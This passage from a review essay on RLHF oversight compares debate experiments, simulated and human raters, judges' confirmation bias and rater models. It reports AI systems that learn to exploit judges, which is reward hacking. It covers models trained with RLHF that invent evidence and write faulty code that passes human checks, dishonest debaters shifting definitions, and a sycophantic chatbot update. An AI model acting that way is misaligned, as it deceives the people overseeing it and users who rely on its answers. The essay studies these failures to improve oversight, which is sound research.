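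The policy's accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares answers with one another. As an invented example, suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 5%. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's verdicts are right 84% of the time at first and about half the time later. The policy still gains by being right, because the judge is still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. But the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 25, and it may disappear if the critic keeps improving.

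Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the choice of task. They argue that the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems, so the other team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Their own policy had room to improve at both solving and criticising. The other team blames the rules, under which the critic has the last word and gains only when the judge rejects the solution.

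The rules can't be the whole explanation, because the main version of Kenton and colleagues' debate has both of those features. Critique length may also matter, since the Qwen critic could write several times as much as the Gemini critic, and the Gemini critic also dominated when it had no length limit. The strength of the judge also played a part, since the Qwen critic took longer to exploit a stronger judge. Nobody has yet varied the task, the length limit and the judge separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

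The experiments also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a fixed critic worked no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the policy. In a small test on ten programming questions, other researchers drew up to 20 solutions for each question and kept the one the judge rated highest. This made solutions less accurate when the judge worked alone, but not when a critic was added. Optimising the critic as well brought only small gains, which could have been due to chance. But picking the best of 20 solutions applies much weaker optimisation pressure than a long training run, and a fixed critic might fail once the policy had learned to exploit it.

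Other forms of debate have also had trouble in training. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a variant called prover–estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Tasks without known answers

In tasks without reference answers, such as open-ended research or judging an essay, a persuasive wrong answer may be harder to recognise than a wrong calculation. Kenton and colleagues suggest training against a weak judge and evaluating the trained policy with a stronger judge that isn't used in training.

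One such experiment, which did not use debate, shows both the promise and the risk of that plan. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against two judges and scored the results with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict directly learned to exploit that judge, and gpt-oss-120b gave the policy low scores. Training against a judge with only 4 billion parameters that reasoned before giving its verdict produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

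But that policy also scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a language model, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3, which are far more capable systems. The small model is more likely to have learned what language models reward than to have learned to write nearly as well as o3. A stronger judge can share the weaknesses of the one used in training, and its scores would then rise along with the reward even if the writing got no better.

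## How far simulated raters resemble people

Human readers might have rated the small Llama model's writing lower than the simulated rater did, and any simulated rater's judgments may differ from people's. To check a simulated rater, researchers can compare its labels with people's labels for the same outputs, or train a policy on each set of labels and compare the policies. The two tests can give different results because some differences in labelling hardly affect training.

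### A perfect rater against a crowd

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated rater that never errs, the usual choice in research on simulated control tasks, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged body to stand, walk or run, once on this rater's answers and once on a paid crowd's. For each task, the crowd saw 200 pairs of clips in each of ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label. More than 2,000 people from 46 countries took part.

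The table gives each policy's return before and after the last round of feedback, as a share of the return from training on the true reward. The second column shows how often the crowd and the simulated rater gave the same answer in the first round.

| Task | Same answer | Before: crowd | Before: simulated | After: crowd | After: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
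| Walk | 75% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The policies performed almost equally well until the last round, when those trained by the simulated rater did better. The policies could perform similarly without the raters agreeing closely on labels. The two raters agreed least on running, but the gap between the policies there was the smallest of the three.

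After the first round alone, the crowd's labels produced better policies than the simulated rater's on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. Early clips mostly show a body flailing, and people often rated two clips equal, which the simulated rater never did. This explanation fits the B-Pref results, where a scripted rater that could answer "equal" did better than the perfect one on four-legged walking.

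Agreement among the people was also a poor guide to how well a policy would perform. It rose from slight in the first round to moderate in the last, just before the crowd's policies fell behind. The walking policy did worse when trained only on the first-round pairs that people agreed on most, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.87 for a random selection of pairs.

Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd fell behind because people can no longer steer a policy once its behaviour resembles the target. The design may also have contributed, because both policies were scored on the reward function that had generated the simulated labels, while the crowd had only a written description of each task. The policy that was meant to learn walking from the crowd ran instead, at times with both feet off the ground. The gap also opened only after the feedback stopped, when each policy trained for another 310,000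 steps without new labels to correct its reward model. The perfect rater is therefore a reasonable substitute for people early in training but a doubtful one during long optimisation, where the worst failures tend to appear. Because the crowd only made comparisons, the experiment cannot show whether protocols would rank the same under human raters as under simulated ones.

### Raters that were too consistent

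In chatbot training, a simulated rater without noise can hide reward hacking altogether. In a 2023 study that introduced a simulator of crowdworkers, policies were first optimised against a reward model trained on real people's choices. As the optimisation got stronger, the policies improved and then got worse. When GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt made the choices instead, the policies kept improving and showed little sign of levelling off.

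To reproduce the decline, the researchers used several language models with different prompts as raters, so that the raters disagreed, and reversed some labels at random. The reversals contributed most of the effect. Such a decline can occur without noise, since Gao and colleagues observed one with a gold model that never contradicted itself. But noise may make the decline appear sooner, within the range of optimisation that an experiment covers.

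The consistent rater, GPT-4, also ranked the training methods wrongly. With its labels, picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, but with human labels reinforcement learning came out ahead. An experimenter using this rater would also have missed the danger of training for too long.

Training on the realistic, noisy labels produced a chatbot that people liked less than one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels. Human judges preferred its answers to a reference system's 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the untrained starting model, 50% for the model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels and 55% for the one trained on human labels. A developer who wants a good chatbot therefore needs a different simulated rater from a researcher who wants to predict the results of training on human feedback. The researchers also matched the noise to one pool of crowdworkers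 and one protocol, pairwise comparison. More careful workers might call for less noise, and nobody knows how much to add when raters give scores or judge debates.

### Predicting one user's reaction

Predicting how a particular user will react to a particular answer is harder than imitating a crowd on average. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before writing the user's next message, the simulator generates a description of the user's opinion of the last answer and a 1-to-5 rating of that answer.

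The rank correlation between the simulators' ratings and the reference ratings was 0.39 to 0.45 on 4,000 conversations the simulators had not seen. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of ratings put the answers in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. Gemma models given only instructions to act like users reached 0.37 to 0.42, and the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.49.

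The reference ratings are Gemini 3.1 Pro's inferences from the conversations, not the users' own ratings, so the figures show how well one model predicts another model's interpretation of a user. Gemini did not score highly even though it had produced the reference ratings. Naous and colleagues also report that, on conversations that real users had rated, their simulators match human judgements more closely than prompted simulators do.

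They also checked whether the simulators complained about an answer when the real user had. The trained simulators had F1 scores of 69 to 73 out of 100, compared with 57 to 72 for the prompted Gemma models. Users complained about 37% of the answers in this test set, so a simulator that complained about every answer would have scored about 54.

Users also leave much of their opinion unsaid. Someone who notices that an answer is incomplete may rephrase the question instead of saying so. In the full set of conversations, Gemini classified about 14% of users' reactions as criticism, 1% as praise, and the rest as neutral. Simulated users who rate every reply honestly, as in most training experiments, give far more feedback than real ones.

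The correlation does not show whether a simulator's errors are random or consistently favour one style of answer, so a simulator with a higher correlation is not necessarily safer for training.

### Judges who favour what they already believe

Experiments on debate usually assume the judge starts with no opinion, but people who oversee an AI system will often know its answer and expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied judges in that position with two groups of people.

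In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew that GPT-3.5 was usually but not always right, and its answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. The average probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting its answer.

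Half of the participants first read the system's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards its preferred answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Kenton and colleagues' language-model judges had similarly rejected more wrong answers after an open debate without becoming more accurate overall.

The second study gave people much more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched online for about 20 minutes. On average, the search left them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check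 its claims, but these brought no improvement.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this differs from ordinary noise. A judge starts out 75% sure of the AI system's answer and then finds equally strong evidence for and against it. A neutral judge stays at 75%. A judge who gives the contrary evidence half its proper weight rises to 83%, and after four such pairs of findings to 96%:

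new log-odds = old log-odds + support − ½ × contrary evidence

Here the log-odds of 75% are about 1.1, and each piece of evidence has a strength of 1. More research makes this judge worse, but it would help a judge whose errors are random.

The study did not completely isolate the bias. People's confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the search helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some questions may also have had evidence online that would mislead even an unbiased judge. Only ten people worked without an AI answer. They got 73% correct, about the same as the others, but individual results ranged from 50% to 90%.

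The judges in consultancy and debate are the simulated raters that would have to change. An experimenter could tell the judge the system's answer and the system's usual accuracy before the debate starts, then measure how often the judge still rejects a wrong answer. Language models also show confirmation bias, but it can have little effect in an experiment that hides the system's answer from the judge.

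### Raters who guess what the AI can do

A rater's opinion of the AI system can also affect comparisons of its behaviour. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. A rater who trusts the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car learns that preference but still swerves now and then, it will eventually fall off the cliff.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, put this into a rater model:

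P(A over B) = σ( α · [ G(A) − G(B) ] )

G(A) is the sum of how much better each action in clip A is than the system's usual behaviour, assuming that the system will later act as the rater expects. The parameter α sets the rater's reliability, as β does in the Bradley-Terry model. The raters in B-Pref count only the reward inside the clip, so their beliefs about the robot cannot change their answers.

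To test whether people's beliefs matter, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving safely and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, they analysed data from 138 participants, 46 in each group.

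People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it does not show how large the effect would be across all the labels a developer collects.

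Dandekar and colleagues then simulated the consequences for training. A robot crosses a grid towards a goal and tries to avoid two cliff squares, but some of its steps are random. The simulated rater has a belief about how often the robot steps randomly. The table gives the trained robot's average return for each belief and each true rate. The last column, calculated from their results, shows each belief's largest loss compared with the best of the four beliefs at the same true rate.

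| Rater's belief about random steps | None in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 | 4.43 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 | 6.21 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 | 4.45 |

A correct belief led to the best result in three of the four columns. For clumsy robots, the rater who expected perfection lost, as the theory predicts, but only narrowly. A designer who cares about the lowest return would choose raters who expect 50% random steps, because their worst result is −7.36. A designer who wants to minimise worst-case regret would choose raters who expect perfect control, because their regret never exceeds 1.09.

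The researchers also prove that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the error. The proof assumes noiseless answers about single steps and a policy that follows all of them, so it offers little assurance for a large network.

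### Answers without a stable preference

Every rater model so far has assumed that the rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people will answer a question they have no opinion on, and give a different answer when asked again months later.

They looked for such answers in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Both use 100-point scales. They found cases in which one person had rated two very similar items, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. Scores were inconsistent in 20% of the 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms.

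Some contradictions were extreme. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and that of a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM and judged that in 25 the person had no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, based on whatever stood out.

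In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

This does not prove that the remaining raters were better, because someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore partly select for severity. Some of the more similar pairs in PluriHarms were also not equivalent, but Ghafouri and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and still found differences of more than 30 points in 17% of ratings of equivalent pairs. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

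Simulated raters would have to change in two ways to resemble people more closely. First, their reliability would have to vary by question. A scripted rater is equally reliable on every question, but a person may be nearly certain about one pair and answer at random on the next. Second, their values would have to shift with the wording of the question. This would violate an assumption of the theorems on strategic raters, which is that each person has fixed utilities and either reports them or lies. A method that estimates each person's weights from their answers will produce weights even for somebody who has no preference, and may then treat those weights as a sincere minority view.

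### Changing the rater instead of the model

If people do not follow the rater model, a developer can try to get them to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared short routes of a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point per move and gains 1 point for each coin it collects and 50 points for reaching its destination.

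The researchers steered people towards preferring either the route with the higher total reward or the route with the smaller regret, meaning the one whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones. These rules can conflict. Winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to the total-reward rule? | Closer to the regret rule? |
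|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Developers cannot display the totals in practice because they do not know the true reward, but the other two methods are practical. The researchers reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" to ask about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule, based on expected results, instead moved people significantly towards the regret rule.

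In most cases, the changed answers also led to reward functions that more often produced near-optimal behaviour. Teaching people the total-reward rule was an exception. People followed the rule closely, but the resulting policies did comparatively badly, so feedback that fits the assumed model better can still be less useful for training.

Most of the groups were very small. Each person judged about 50 pairs in the teaching experiment, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results. All of the participants had also learned the true reward as a list of points before they began, which somebody judging essays doesn't have.

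Even so, the results undermine the usual practice of choosing a rater model first and then testing every protocol with it. The wording of a question is part of the protocol, and it changed how people answered. In the notation used earlier, the set of possible raters H depends on the protocol p, so the worst case becomes

W(p) = min Q(p, h, s), over all h in H(p) and s in S

A protocol that looks fragile with untrained raters may be safe with trained ones. But if a protocol requires tiring calculations, people may be worse raters than the simulation assumed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this is why training in the regret rule did not carry over to the second game, where participants reported more difficulty concentrating.

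### When policies exploit real people

None of these experiments let a policy search for people's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues came closer in 2024 by training language models with a standard RLHF pipeline and then asking people to check the answers within three to ten minutes. Training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and about 18 on programming problems. The models did not get better at either task, but they learned to pick or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to run.

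The general pattern had already appeared in simulations. Gao and colleagues had seen approval and quality diverge in 2022, and judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had become less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The new findings were the size of the effect on people and the evidence that ordinary training could produce it without any instruction to mislead. Scripted raters could not have shown this effect because their error rates stay fixed.

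In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Simulations had not predicted the main problems they found. Dishonest debaters often won by using ambiguous terms and changing what they meant when challenged. The researchers responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has not seen how the argument developed and so cannot adjust its definitions to suit.

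A harder problem was that a dishonest debater could still present a long argument whose flaw nobody could find. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If the honest debater challenges one step, that step will probably be sound, and the judge will see no reason to reject the argument. The method from the prime-counting example fails here because it depends on an opponent who can tell which half of the count is wrong.

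The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits could not have revealed a weakness to ambiguity or to long chains of reasoning, because the debaters could show the judge only a few genuine pixels. Later experiments with language models allowed both tactics, but most used debaters that had not been trained to win.

The clearest match between simulation and practice is the overly flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that adding this reward and making other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

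Williams and colleagues had seen similar behaviour with simulated users in 2024, but their policy targeted gullible users, while OpenAI described a broader change in the chatbot's manner. The simulation therefore predicted the direction of the failure better than its form. It also had only one source of reward, so it could not show how adding user ratings would upset a balance between several reward sources.

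OpenAI's checks before the release had looked good, and a small number of users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy. The trial relied on the same kind of immediate approval that had helped to cause the problem. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment had also shown this weakness.
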